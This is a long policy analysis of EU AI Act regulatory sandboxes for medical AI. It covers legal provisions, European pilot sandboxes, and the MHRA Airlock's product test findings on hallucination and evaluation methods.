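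If the tests reveal a significant risk, the developer must reduce it adequately. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the tests or the developer's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. The authority also keeps its other enforcement powers, and a developer who joins is showing an unfinished product to officials who may later have power over it. Under Article 57, authorities must use their discretion to support innovation, within the limits of the law.

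### Reusing patients' data

Hospitals collect photographs and biopsy results to treat people. EU data protection law restricts the use of personal data for a new purpose, and is especially strict about health data. Inside a sandbox, Article 59 lets a developer develop, train and test a system using personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose, but only if the system serves a substantial public interest. The permitted areas include the detection, diagnosis and treatment of disease, so the skin tool would fit.

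The developer may use the data only if this is necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, restrict access to authorised people, keep logs, and delete the data when its participation ends or the retention period runs out. The work must not lead to any decision about the people whose data it uses.

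The skin firm may struggle to pass the necessity test for its training images, since a close-up of a mole can often be used for training without the patient's name. It has a stronger case for using identifiable data in follow-up, because checking whether a patient with a low score later turned out to have melanoma means linking two records, and whoever links them must know whose they are.

Article 59 removes one legal obstacle for hospitals that are willing to share data, but it does not oblige them to do so. National laws that restrict the use of medical records to stated purposes still take precedence.

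Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted in place of an older provision, also lets makers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data without a sandbox where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The safeguards resemble those of Article 59. A firm that only needs to check performance across ethnic groups may find this quicker than applying to a sandbox.

### Testing on real patients

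In the AI Act, "real-world" testing means trying a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, before it goes on sale. Article 60 governs these tests when developers run them outside a sandbox. The MHRA used the term differently in the Airlock, for work on past or synthetic data.

Article 60 originally applied only to the stand-alone high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to products covered by EU safety laws, including the two device regulations. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

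The AI Act now reaches medical devices, but it does not replace the existing rules on testing them, so the skin firm cannot try its tool in a GP surgery under the Act alone. According to a recital of the Omnibus, the extension does not affect other EU or national law on testing such products. For a medical device, the MDR's rules on clinical investigations still apply, and for an IVD, the IVDR's rules on performance studies. A clinical investigation to support approval needs a detailed plan, an ethics committee's review, patients' informed consent, arrangements to compensate anyone the study injures, and an application to the national device authority.

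The safest reading is that the firm must satisfy both laws. Under Article 60, it would submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. If the authority did not respond within 30 days, the plan would count as approved unless national law rules that out. The firm would also have to register the test and obtain informed consent. The test could last six months and be extended once for another six.

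Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's output. This is difficult for a melanoma tool, because if a GP sends a patient home due to a low score and the mole turns out to be cancer, the delay cannot be undone. The firm could avoid the problem by referring every patient whom either the GP or the tool flags, so that the tool could add referrals but not prevent them. Such a test would measure how many cancers the tool detects that GPs miss, but not whether GPs come to trust low scores too much, which is the main danger once the product is on sale.

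A developer in a sandbox includes its real-world testing plan in the sandbox plan and agrees the safeguards with the authority. The Commission's recitals allow tests of regulated products in a sandbox if the device authority takes part, but other laws on testing still apply. A sandbox can therefore bring the officials together and spare the firm from explaining its study several times, but it does not remove the need for an ethics committee's opinion.

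### Who is responsible for a medical device

The AI Act created no European regulator for medical AI. Article 74 makes the market surveillance authority for medical devices responsible for those products under the AI Act as well, although a member state may name another body if it ensures that the two coordinate. An office with no medical background may run the sandbox. In Germany, for example, the public guidance, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, comes from the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy and telecoms networks.

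The skin firm might therefore deal with the sandbox authority, the device authority and, because it uses patients' photographs, the data protection authority. Article 57 requires the sandbox authority to involve the others and let them supervise the parts they are responsible for. The firm's protection from fines under device law and data protection law depends on this.

A notified body will eventually have to assess the product, and device law forbids it to act as a consultant to the makers it assesses. The Commission's recitals nonetheless encourage authorities to involve notified bodies in sandboxes where appropriate, so that they learn early about the work and about current benchmarks and test methods. This involvement must not compromise their duties.

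The recitals do not settle how a notified body can help to shape a test and then assess the result impartially. A sandbox could invite only notified bodies that will not assess the product, or it could discuss test methods with them in general terms, without discussing the individual device. In the Airlock, the expert committee and the MHRA's staff already separate the Approved Bodies from the companies.

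### What the exit report is worth

At the end of the sandbox, the authority must give the developer an exit report that describes the activities, their results and the lessons. On request, it must also give the developer written proof of the activities the developer completed successfully. The developer can submit both documents in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

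This legal duty is weak because the Act doesn't specify a number of days or a discount. According to the Commission's recitals, leaving a sandbox is not an approval and, unlike following a harmonised standard, creates no presumption of conformity.

The skin firm's report could still save time. A notified body may ask why the firm judged 5,000 photographs to be enough, or how it chose its categories of skin tone. If the report shows that the authority discussed and accepted these choices, the assessor has less reason to reopen them. The report will help much less if the firm has since retrained the model, because the results then describe an earlier version.

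Article 57 also gives the documents weight only as evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The notified body has no duty to treat the exit report favourably when it checks a medical device against the MDR, which it does in the same procedure. It may use the test results as clinical evidence, but it will judge them as it would any other data.

Under Article 58, participation in a sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU, so a notified body in Germany has to consider a sandbox report from Spain. The public can see the report only if the developer and the authority both agree, and the Commission can read it only if the developer agrees.

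For makers of medical devices, timing may matter as much as legal weight. If the skin firm applied on 2 August 2027, the deadline for its country to have a sandbox, it might not get an answer until 2 November. A nine-month project starting then would end on 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to devices. A firm that applied later, or whose project took longer, would probably start its assessment without the report.

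### Fines and liability

A participant will not receive an administrative fine for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same applies to other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

This protection is limited. It covers only fines, so an authority can still halt a test or demand changes. Under Article 2, the AI Act does not apply to most research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, so a developer who works only on old photographs has few ways of infringing it. The protection matters more in real-world testing, which is not exempt. Article 57 ties the protection to participation in the sandbox, and a firm would be rash to assume that it still holds two years after launch.

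For breaches of the high-risk duties, the AI Act's maximum fine for an SME is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. A skin firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000. Under data protection law, the maximum for serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, even for small firms. Actual fines on small companies are usually far below that, but protection from data protection fines still matters most to the skin firm. It has that protection only if the data protection authority takes an active part in the sandbox.

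The developer remains liable for any damage that its experiments cause to third parties, and Article 57 makes no exception for a developer who followed every instruction. The state can choose to forgo a fine because the fine is owed to the state, but a claim for compensation belongs to the injured person. If the sandbox cancelled that claim, a patient whose melanoma went undetected in a test would bear the losses from an experiment that was meant to benefit the developer. The developer also knows its product best and can buy insurance. The FCA took the same approach in 2015, when its letters to firms left customers' claims intact.

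The Airlock gives participants no such protection from fines, and an Approved Body has no duty to give them credit for the published report. Participants also need protection less, because the MHRA keeps the tests separate from patient care. The EU scheme's rules on fines and liability matter because it permits tests that are closer to practice.

### Will authorities have the staff?

Ahern sees three difficulties for the EU scheme: the capacity of the authorities, the coordination between them, and whether developers will want to join. On capacity, she points out that the Act expects national authorities to promote innovation, explain the law, supervise companies and enforce the rules all at once. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time per firm. Ahern cites a 2020 World Bank report that found innovation hubs, where regulators answer questions from any firm, may help far more small companies,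 and sooner.

By Ahern's count, 19 of the 27 member states had a sandbox for financial technology in 2024, so many have some experience of running one. But the people who ran them work for financial regulators and have probably never read a clinical evaluation.

The Act requires member states to give their authorities sufficient resources. Member states can also pool their efforts or ask the Commission for technical support. The Commission's recitals encourage authorities to use existing EU-funded test facilities. The Commission must also build a single website where any developer can ask the authorities questions and seek non-binding guidance, which is similar to the hubs that the World Bank favoured.

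The AI Act's sandbox rules don't guarantee a minimum number of staff or places. Article 58 requires sandboxes to keep up with demand, but the recitals allow an authority to limit its intake to what it can handle. An authority with four officials will therefore accept only a few projects.

### Could developers shop for an easy sandbox?

Ahern worries that the authorities running national sandboxes will interpret the Act differently and that developers will pick the sandbox that suits them, which she calls sandbox arbitrage. Marcelin similarly argues that if some authorities have more money and staff than others, companies may choose the less strict ones, and enforcement of the Act would become uneven.

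The November regulation is the main source of common rules for national sandboxes. Authorities should apply common criteria and use templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, and should depart from these only where a project strictly requires it. They must also publish annual reports or extracts from them. When Marcelin wrote in April, none of these rules was in force and countries were designing their sandboxes on their own. Countries that started early may now have to adjust their sandboxes.

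Mutual recognition means that a sandbox report counts in every EU country. Firms therefore do not have to repeat a project in each one, but they also have more reason to choose a lenient sandbox. Under the recitals, any developer within the Act's scope may apply, so a French firm could apply to a sandbox in another country.

Because the exit report has little force, a lenient sandbox can do only limited harm, at least with medical devices. A firm that found an undemanding authority would get a favourable report, but a notified body would still examine the product and could give the report little weight if the tests were poor. A lenient sandbox could do more harm with systems that need no outside assessment, because the next check might come only after sale. For medical AI, the greater risk is that two authorities give honest but conflicting advice on a question such as how much human oversight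 is enough, and that a notified body in yet another country disagrees with both.

### Would a developer want to join?

Participation is voluntary, and Ahern doubts that sandboxes offer developers enough to make them join. Sandboxes provide no relief from the rules or presumption of conformity, and developers may fear for their trade secrets. They can also go directly to the ordinary route of standards and conformity assessment.

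The Act protects developers' secrets fairly well, since authorities must keep what they learn confidential and the developer can veto publication of the exit report. Participants get no relief from the rules and no presumption of conformity, but they do get free guidance, protection from fines and a report that assessors must consider. These benefits are worth more until the delayed standards for the AI Act arrive, because developers have few other ways to learn what an authority expects. Once good standards exist, fewer firms will need the sandbox.

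A medical developer may also hesitate because a device on sale before 2 August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A firm that is nearly ready may therefore gain more from launching quickly than from a year of supervised preparation. The sandbox makes most sense for a firm that will launch after that date or, like the skin firm, expects to change its product often.

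Some European sandboxes may go further and relax rules. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general that allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). This is unlikely to help makers of medical AI, because the Commission proposed the principles for areas that EU sandbox legislation does not yet cover (Europalov, *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser*, 2026), and the AI Act already covers sandboxes for medical AI.

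### If device law changes

The pending revision of the device regulations could change how these rules apply to medical developers. The European Commission announced the revision in its *2025 Annual Progress Report on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025) as a way to enhance innovation in the sector. The Commission wants to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which covers products whose own laws are to absorb the AI requirements.

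The move would also affect sandboxes. Under Article 2 as the Omnibus amended it, the sandbox rules in Articles 57 to 59 apply to Section B products only to the extent that their own legislation has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements. Until the device regulations did so, the skin firm could lose its claim to a place in an AI sandbox. Real-world testing would change too, because a new Article 60a leaves each member state to decide whether to allow such tests for Section B products under the AI Act, and to write the framework for them.

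Lawmakers can close the gap by following the approach used for machinery, which the Omnibus has already moved. The Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. The proposal would also allow sandboxes under the device regulations, which currently have none.

Parliament and the member states may still change this. But a developer that enters a national sandbox in 2027 could finish its project after its product has left the scheme. The tests and data would still be useful, because device law requires clinical evidence in any case. However, the notified body might no longer be required to consider the exit report.

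## Medical AI in Europe's first sandboxes

Before the AI Act required sandboxes, some European authorities ran trial sandboxes that included medical AI. The most detailed public account comes from a German pilot in 2025, in which three authorities worked with two medical device firms. Officials took the firms through the steps of a simulated AI Act sandbox, but the firms got none of the Act's legal protections. Spain's national sandbox, the EU-funded EUSAiR programme, and the French and Norwegian data protection authorities worked under other rules, so their results are not equally strong evidence.

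### Three German authorities and two start-ups

The Bundesnetzagentur started the pilot in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. The project ran for seven months, including about five months of sandbox work. ZEVEDI, a research network of Hessian universities, advised the authorities and wrote the final report. The German version, *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* (2026), came out in March, and the English version, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), in April.

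The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026) names the firms as avisé labs and Katulu. The founder of avisé labs set it up in 2018 to support dermatology with AI and later moved into neurology, dentistry and intensive care, according to a conference profile, IMCAS's *Marius Khan*. Katulu works on federated learning, which trains a shared model on data held in several places without gathering the data in one place. Hannover Messe's *How machines learn from each other without learning about each other* (2023) presents the technique as a solution for factories whose owners won't share their data. Hospitals have a similar problem. The final report does not describe the product either firm brought to the pilot.

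The authorities drew up a schedule for each firm instead of the sandbox plan that the Act requires. They met regularly to compare experiences, and called in trade associations, scientists and other public bodies when they needed expertise. They changed the focus several times. The central questions turned out to be where the AI Act overlaps with the MDR and with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

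Nobody tested the two start-ups' software, because both products were at an early stage and neither firm had test data it could lawfully use. The heise online news report *Artificial intelligence in medical devices* described a controlled environment in which the start-ups tested the possibilities and limits of the rules, but in practice they did this on paper.

The missing data is one of the pilot's more useful results, because a sandbox set up under the AI Act might have helped. The firms could have relied on Article 59 to reuse patients' data only in such a sandbox.

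At the end, each firm received an exit report that set out the work done and the authorities' recommendations, including a roadmap. The firms also learned which authority was responsible for what, which ZEVEDI counts among the important practical benefits. This is plausible because state authorities in Germany often do the market surveillance for federal and EU laws, so a small firm could take weeks to find the right office.

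### Where device law and the AI Act overlap

In May 2026 the three authorities published a general version of the roadmap, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025), which describes the law as of the end of 2025. It covers a device that already meets the MDR and becomes a high-risk AI system when its maker adds an AI component. Most of the comparison is just as useful for a new product.

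Many of the AI Act's duties can go into systems and documents that a device maker has to keep anyway:

| Duty | What the MDR already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process throughout the product's life | Risks specific to AI, covered in the same process |
| Technical documentation | A description of the software, its architecture and how it processes data | How the AI was developed, on what data, and how it performed in tests, in the same file |
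| Quality management | A documented system that covers design, clinical evaluation and monitoring | Procedures for managing data and changes to the AI, in the same system |
| Instructions for use | The device's purpose, functions and limits | Accuracy figures, help with interpreting outputs, and any changes planned in advance |
| Monitoring after sale | Active collection and analysis of safety and performance data | A documented plan that also draws on the system's automatic logs |
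| Correcting faults | Immediate correction, and a warning to authorities if the risk is serious | Largely the same duty |
| Keeping records | At least 10 years, or 15 for implants | 10 years |

The AI Act lets small firms submit simplified technical documentation, but this may save them less work than they expect because the MDR has no equivalent. A device has a single technical file that must satisfy both laws, and the Bundesnetzagentur warns that a small maker may therefore end up writing some or all of the AI sections in full.

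The AI Act's largest addition to the MDR's requirements concerns data. The MDR deals mainly with the clinical data that shows a device is safe and works. The AI Act also regulates the data used to build and test the system, which it divides into three sets. The skin firm would adjust its model on training data, use validation data to choose the score at which the tool flags a mole, and measure the result on test data kept separate from both. The data must be relevant and representative, and the firm must check it for bias and gaps.

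The authorities read the two laws together as requiring that each data set, and the data collected after sale, include enough cases to support conclusions about all the intended patients. Even a large set may not have enough. Suppose the skin firm has 5,000 test photographs, of which 250 show melanoma and 200 (4%) are of dark skin. If melanoma is equally common in that group, only 10 of the 200 photographs show it. Missing one cancer would cut the detection rate on dark skin from 100% to 90%, so the test could not show whether the tool works as well on dark skin as on lighter skin.

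If the data is personal, the firm also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for cleaning and labelling it. The roadmap advises firms to check this before development starts. The pilot's two firms had no lawful test data, which supports this advice.

The MDR requires repeatable, reliable performance that suits the device's intended purpose. The AI Act adds that the maker must choose accuracy measures, check the device against them on test or benchmark data, and state them in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum percentage, so the skin firm would have to decide for itself that catching 95% of melanomas is enough, defend that figure, and keep meeting it as the model changes.

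The system must also be robust to errors and unexpected inputs. The authorities suggest that makers consider methods for estimating the uncertainty of the AI's output, so that the skin tool could give no score for a blurred photograph. For cyber security, makers can rely partly on the MDR's rules for protecting stored data, but they must also cover attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data or altering an image to cause a wrong result.

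The AI Act requires automatic logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes and support monitoring after sale. The MDR has no direct equivalent. If the skin tool recorded which version of the model produced each score, the firm could later trace a missed melanoma to a particular update. Logs that contain patients' data need their own legal basis under the GDPR.

Device law covers human oversight only in part. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop using it, and that they are aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests treating much of this as risk management, in which developers first design out the danger, then add alarms, and rely on warnings in the instructions last. For the skin tool, this would mean changing how the screen presents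 a low score before adding another warning to the manual.

The AI Act also gives duties to the clinic as a deployer, a role that the MDR doesn't have. A clinic that uses the skin tool would have to follow the instructions, assign trained people to supervise it, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If the clinic suspected that the tool was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and tell the firm and the authorities. A maker that wants to sell to hospitals will probably have to help them meet these duties.

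The roadmap is a good checklist, but it mostly sets existing rules side by side. It does not answer the questions that would cost the skin firm most to resolve, such as how many melanomas on dark skin are needed for a fair test, or when the firm has done enough about automation bias. The authorities themselves say that it does not replace an assessment of each product.

### How to choose and supervise participants

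According to ZEVEDI, a sandbox should take only cases with a fundamental legal uncertainty that holds back innovation, matters to other firms too, and cannot be settled by hiring a lawyer. It says authorities should send firms that only need general advice elsewhere, for example to EU-funded testing facilities or innovation hubs.

The question of which class the skin tool belongs in would probably fail this test, because a competent adviser can answer it by applying the MDR's Rule 11. A question about how to show that a model retrained every three months still meets the AI Act would be more likely to pass. The test also counts against the pilot, because a good law firm could have written much of the roadmap.

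ZEVEDI wants applicants to have planning documents, technical documentation and testable software, but also a product that can still be changed. The authority should check before admission whether usable test data exists. The pilot's two cases would have struggled to meet this condition. To address this, ZEVEDI proposes a maturity model that sorts projects by stage of development so that the authority can offer each the right kind of help. An early project might get a study of its regulatory feasibility, and a nearly finished one a last technical check before launch.

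The firm must also provide staff who know the whole project and have time for it, and, if necessary, a business plan. These requests are reasonable, but small companies, which the AI Act prioritises, may struggle to meet them. In a firm of ten, the person who knows the whole project is probably also running the company. ZEVEDI also wants some larger, more experienced companies to take part, because authorities may learn things from them that they could not learn from start-ups.

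The firms expected more advice than the authorities could give. Sandbox officials may explain what the law requires and what a regulator will look for, but they do not act as the firm's lawyers. ZEVEDI therefore recommends making this clear before the work begins. Confidentiality also mattered a great deal to the firms, and the rules on it should be settled in advance, in writing if necessary. The German edition also suggests measures such as a standard non-disclosure agreement, secure data rooms, and a short anonymised public summary of every case.

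ZEVEDI advises against a rigid procedure because companies join voluntarily and will not accept forms that do not fit their case. It recommends that authorities develop a "routine of flexibility" instead. But if every project runs differently, a notified body will find it harder to judge how far to rely on an exit report. A common structure for the exit report, which ZEVEDI also recommends, would solve part of this problem and leave the rest of the procedure flexible.

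ZEVEDI leaves open how authorities can use one company's confidential information without distorting competition. For example, a sandbox might help the skin firm design a test for dark skin, and a competitor might apply a year later with the same question. The officials may pass on the first firm's work if they use what they learned, but ignoring it would mean knowingly giving worse advice.

### What would hold in a sandbox with legal effect

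The advice on confidentiality, communication and staffing should carry over, because it concerns how officials and companies work together, and the pilot involved real ones. But it rests on only two cases, both from the medical device sector. The selection criteria are less certain still, because the pilot recruited two willing firms and so did not test how the criteria work when an authority must reject applicants and defend its decision on appeal.

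The comparison of the two laws still applies where the law has not changed, but some of it was soon out of date. The roadmap stated that makers of AI medical devices could do real-world testing under the AI Act only inside a sandbox, and noted that a change was pending. Since August 2026, Article 60 has also allowed such tests outside a sandbox. The Commission's proposal to take medical devices out of the default high-risk regime is a larger risk, because it would make much of the comparison obsolete.

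The pilot could not test the features that distinguish the EU scheme from ordinary advice. The authorities had no real-world tests to stop and no fines to waive, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. The exit reports came from a simulated sandbox, so no notified body has to take them into account.

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) states that exit reports may significantly speed up conformity assessment. This is a forecast, since neither product was close to an assessment when the pilot ended and none of the three authorities in charge assesses medical devices. A trial that included a notified body from the start and followed a product through to certification would be much better evidence.

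### Spain and the EUSAiR pilots

Spain set up its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and opened it in 2025. Under the decree, participants have to apply the high-risk requirements to their own systems and assess how well they comply, with guidance from the authorities. But the requirements were not yet binding EU law, and the decree could not give participants the benefits that the AI Act later attached to sandboxes.

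In December 2025 AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published practical guides to the high-risk requirements, which are the Spanish scheme's main public output for medical developers. The guides, written for all sectors, can help the skin firm organise its risk management or data checks, but the firm would still need something like the German roadmap to see which of that work its MDR file already covers. The Spanish scheme has published no comparable account of a medical device going through the sandbox, so it offers little evidence on how device and AI authorities work together.

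EUSAiR is a two-year project, funded by the EU's Digital Europe programme, to help countries set up AI sandboxes. Its pilots were due to run from October 2025 to June 2026, with room for up to 90 cases from companies of any size and sector, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance. Companies could try their systems in real or simulated environments and get expert advice on complying with the AI Act. Germany took part in EUSAiR as well as running its own pilot.

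With 90 cases, EUSAiR could show which problems recur across products and countries, something two German firms cannot do. Its usefulness for medical AI depends on how many cases were medical devices and whether device regulators took part. The results would be hard to use if they didn't separate real from simulated settings, because a company learns something about its product by trying it on real users but learns mainly about the rules by working through a scenario. All the pilots were due to finish before the AI Act's sandbox provisions began to apply in August 2026, so none could lead to an exit report with the Act's legal effects.

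### Health projects at the French and Norwegian data protection authorities

Data protection authorities have supervised health AI under a law already in force, so their sandboxes dealt with real legal obligations, although only those concerning personal data.

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, devoted its first sandbox, in 2021, to digital health. It supported 12 projects, four of them intensively. Participants got legal and technical advice and had to comply with the GDPR throughout. One of the four projects came from Lille University Hospital, which worked with the research institute Inria on federated learning across several hospitals' data stores. Federated learning trains a model where the records are held, so no hospital has to send its patients' files elsewhere. Data protection law still applies, because each hospital processes personal data and a trained model can sometimes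 reveal details about the people whose records were used to train it.

A similar problem held up the German pilot, where both firms lacked lawful test data. Katulu specialises in the technique that the Lille project was exploring. A developer without such data might benefit more from using a data protection sandbox first and an AI Act sandbox once it has something to test.

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, runs a sandbox for AI and publishes a report on each project. Two of the projects came from hospitals. Helse Bergen, the health trust in Bergen, wanted to predict which patients were likely to return to hospital, so that staff could follow them up more closely. Akershus University Hospital, near Oslo, was developing an algorithm to estimate the chance of heart failure from electrocardiograms, which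 are recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

In the Akershus project, the sandbox examined whether the algorithm worked less well for some groups of patients. The skin firm faces the same question about skin tones, and the AI Act now requires makers of high-risk systems to examine it. The Norwegian sandbox thus addressed part of what the AI Act would later require, using data protection law, which requires personal data to be used fairly.

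The French and Norwegian advice on the GDPR is the easiest part of this experience to apply elsewhere, because the same regulation applies across the EU and in Norway. A German hospital can learn from how Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, reasoned about fairness, although national health law may lead to a different answer on access to records. Neither the French nor the Norwegian data protection authority could tell a developer whether its clinical evidence was good enough. In an AI Act sandbox, data protection and medical device authorities can supervise the same project.

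### Since August 2026

Germany has passed its law implementing the AI Act, the *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority for the AI Act except where the law provides otherwise. According to ZEVEDI's summary, an earlier draft also gave the agency the job of running at least one sandbox. Since the agency also led the simulation, it is in a good position to use the results. But no authority appears to have announced between August and early December 2026 that it had admitted a medical product to an AI Act sandbox.

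A different kind of sandbox for health AI has opened at the Bosch Health Campus in Stuttgart. On 31 July 2026 the state of Baden-Württemberg announced that the sandbox, called SAINDBOX, was ready for outside participants after about a year of preparation, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Bundesweit einzigartiges KI-Reallabor für Gesundheitsversorgung startet* (2026). The state has funded it with about €1 million a year since 2025. Twice a year, an external advisory board will choose a limited number of projects to receive up to 12 months of regulatory support, but no money.

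Its main project so far is an AI application that directs patients to the right level of care. The team will try it first in general practice, paediatrics and an emergency department, which brings the developers closer to daily care than the federal pilot did. The application also raises the problem of intended purpose that the Airlock's applicants faced, because software that sends a patient to a GP instead of a hospital may be making a medical judgement.

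SAINDBOX shares the AI Act's aim of regulatory learning, but it is run by a health campus with a state grant, and only a competent authority can set up a sandbox under the Act. Its participants therefore cannot count on protection from fines or on an exit report that notified bodies must consider.

The German word for a sandbox, *Reallabor*, covers many kinds of test site, so developers cannot tell from the name alone whether a scheme is a regulatory sandbox. Bosch Health Campus' *Infrastrukturen für KI-Entwickler mit Fokus Health* (2026) lists a *Reallabor* called AI4U, which offers a mobile app for dealing with feelings, along with "living labs" at hospitals and universities. Before applying to any of them, the skin firm should ask which authority runs the scheme and whether it will issue an exit report under Article 57.

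## What the Airlock's product tests found

Most of the firms in the AI Airlock tested their software, unlike the two firms in the German pilot. Some measured how often their product made mistakes. Others looked for the point where a product starts to do a medical job its maker never claimed for it.

The MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but the phase 2 firms ran all the tests, analysed the results and wrote the case studies in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). Every firm had an interest in a good result, so the design of each test matters as much as the headline number.

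### Philips: one language model marks another

Radiologists end a scan report with an "impression", a short summary of the main findings. Philips is developing AutoImpression, software that uses a large language model to write this summary. Testing it requires many varied reports, including some with unusual findings that real collections may lack. Philips therefore asked whether one language model could write realistic reports for testing and another could assess the summaries.

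Philips started with MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from one American medical centre. A model produced 4,000 synthetic reports by keeping the layout and type of scan from existing reports and inventing new findings. Philips used software to compare the medical content of each synthetic report with its original. Most pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where scores near 1 mean the two are almost the same. Philips took this as a sign that the new reports resembled real ones without copying them.

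Two radiologists compared 20 of the pairs, and one of them could not tell which reports were synthetic. But their scores did not agree consistently, and on one question, when one radiologist scored a pair higher, the other tended to score it lower. With so few pairs and no agreed human standard, Philips could not show that the software's similarity scores were a good guide to radiologists' judgments.

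The second model, the judge, marked each summary out of 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and "groundedness", meaning whether the report supports what the summary states. Two radiologists then reviewed 70 of the marked summaries and agreed with 84% of the marks for clarity, 78% for groundedness, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness.

The judge tended to give high marks, often 9, which makes these figures less reassuring. If most summaries are good, a judge that gives everything high marks will agree with radiologists most of the time and still miss the dangerous summaries. The judge also gave higher marks to summaries that included recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. The radiologists thought that some recommendations, such as advice to operate, went beyond a radiologist's role.

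A stricter check is to plant errors and see whether the judge finds them. Philips did this with 20 real and 20 synthetic reports, making five faulty versions of each, for example by swapping left and right. The pilot report gives no figure for how many of these errors the judge caught.

Another problem was that, according to the MHRA, the training data of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model used in the study, had included MIMIC-IV. Good practice keeps training and test data apart, because a model may do well on material it was trained on. The MHRA also warns of "circularity" when one language model checks another, since both may miss the same errors.

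Philips ran out of time to check AutoImpression's clinical accuracy, so the study cannot show whether the product is safe. It is more useful as a lesson in how to test such products. A summary that names the wrong kidney should fail even if it is well written, and the MHRA recommends guidance on pass/fail criteria for serious clinical errors like this, in addition to scores for quality.

### AutoMedica: no hallucinations in 436 answers

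AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions about treatment. It searches a verified collection of NICE guidelines and medicines information, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is meant to stop the model from filling gaps with plausible but made-up information.

The firm compared SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model. UK doctors received random clinical questions and answered them with one of the two systems, without knowing which. AutoMedica had calculated beforehand that 203 answers per system would be enough to detect the difference it expected between a hallucination rate of zero for SmartGuideline and about 5% for ChatGPT-4o.

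An early version of SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 413 answers, but it failed to answer 35 questions (8.5%). AutoMedica had restricted it so tightly that it struggled with slightly different wording. The firm added medicines data and tested a later version:

| System | Answers | Hallucinations | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

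The difference in hallucinations is far too large to be due to chance, but the tool's true hallucination rate may still be above zero. If the tool hallucinates in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in 436 independent answers is (1 − *p*)^436. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.69%, or one answer in 145.

In a hospital group where doctors ask 1,000 questions a day, a hallucination rate of 0.7% would mean seven false answers a day. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, AutoMedica would need about 3,000 answers in a row without a hallucination.

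Even the 0.7% limit holds only if the test questions resemble those that doctors ask in practice. AutoMedica took its questions from NICE guidance and the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines. SmartGuideline searches the same sources, so most questions probably had an answer for the tool to find. Doctors will also ask about rare combinations of illnesses that no guideline covers, and a model is most likely to invent something in those cases.

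AutoMedica also scored each system's risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. SmartGuideline scored 2 and ChatGPT-4o scored 9. The firm gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest severity score because none had occurred, which confuses severity with likelihood. Each made-up drug dose would be just as harmful whether such errors happened once a year or once a day. AutoMedica treated a failure to answer as carrying no clinical risk, which is reasonable if the doctor then opens the guideline but less so if the doctor relies on memory.

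The firm also asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each to see whether its answers changed. On one measure of meaning, the repeated answers were 97% similar on average. This is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a few differences that would harm a patient, because a sentence recommending 5 mg of a drug is also very similar to one recommending 50 mg.

The test supports only the conclusion that this tool, with retrieval, made up far less information than a general chatbot did. AutoMedica did not compare it with doctors looking up guidelines in the usual way, and did not have time to try the same method with other models.

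### OncoFlow: explaining a recommendation

Teams of cancer specialists meet to decide on treatment, and someone must first collect the facts from scans and laboratory reports. OncoFlow's software extracts those facts and matches each patient to treatment guidelines. The firm wanted to know whether doctors must choose between simple software they can understand and a more accurate language model they can't.

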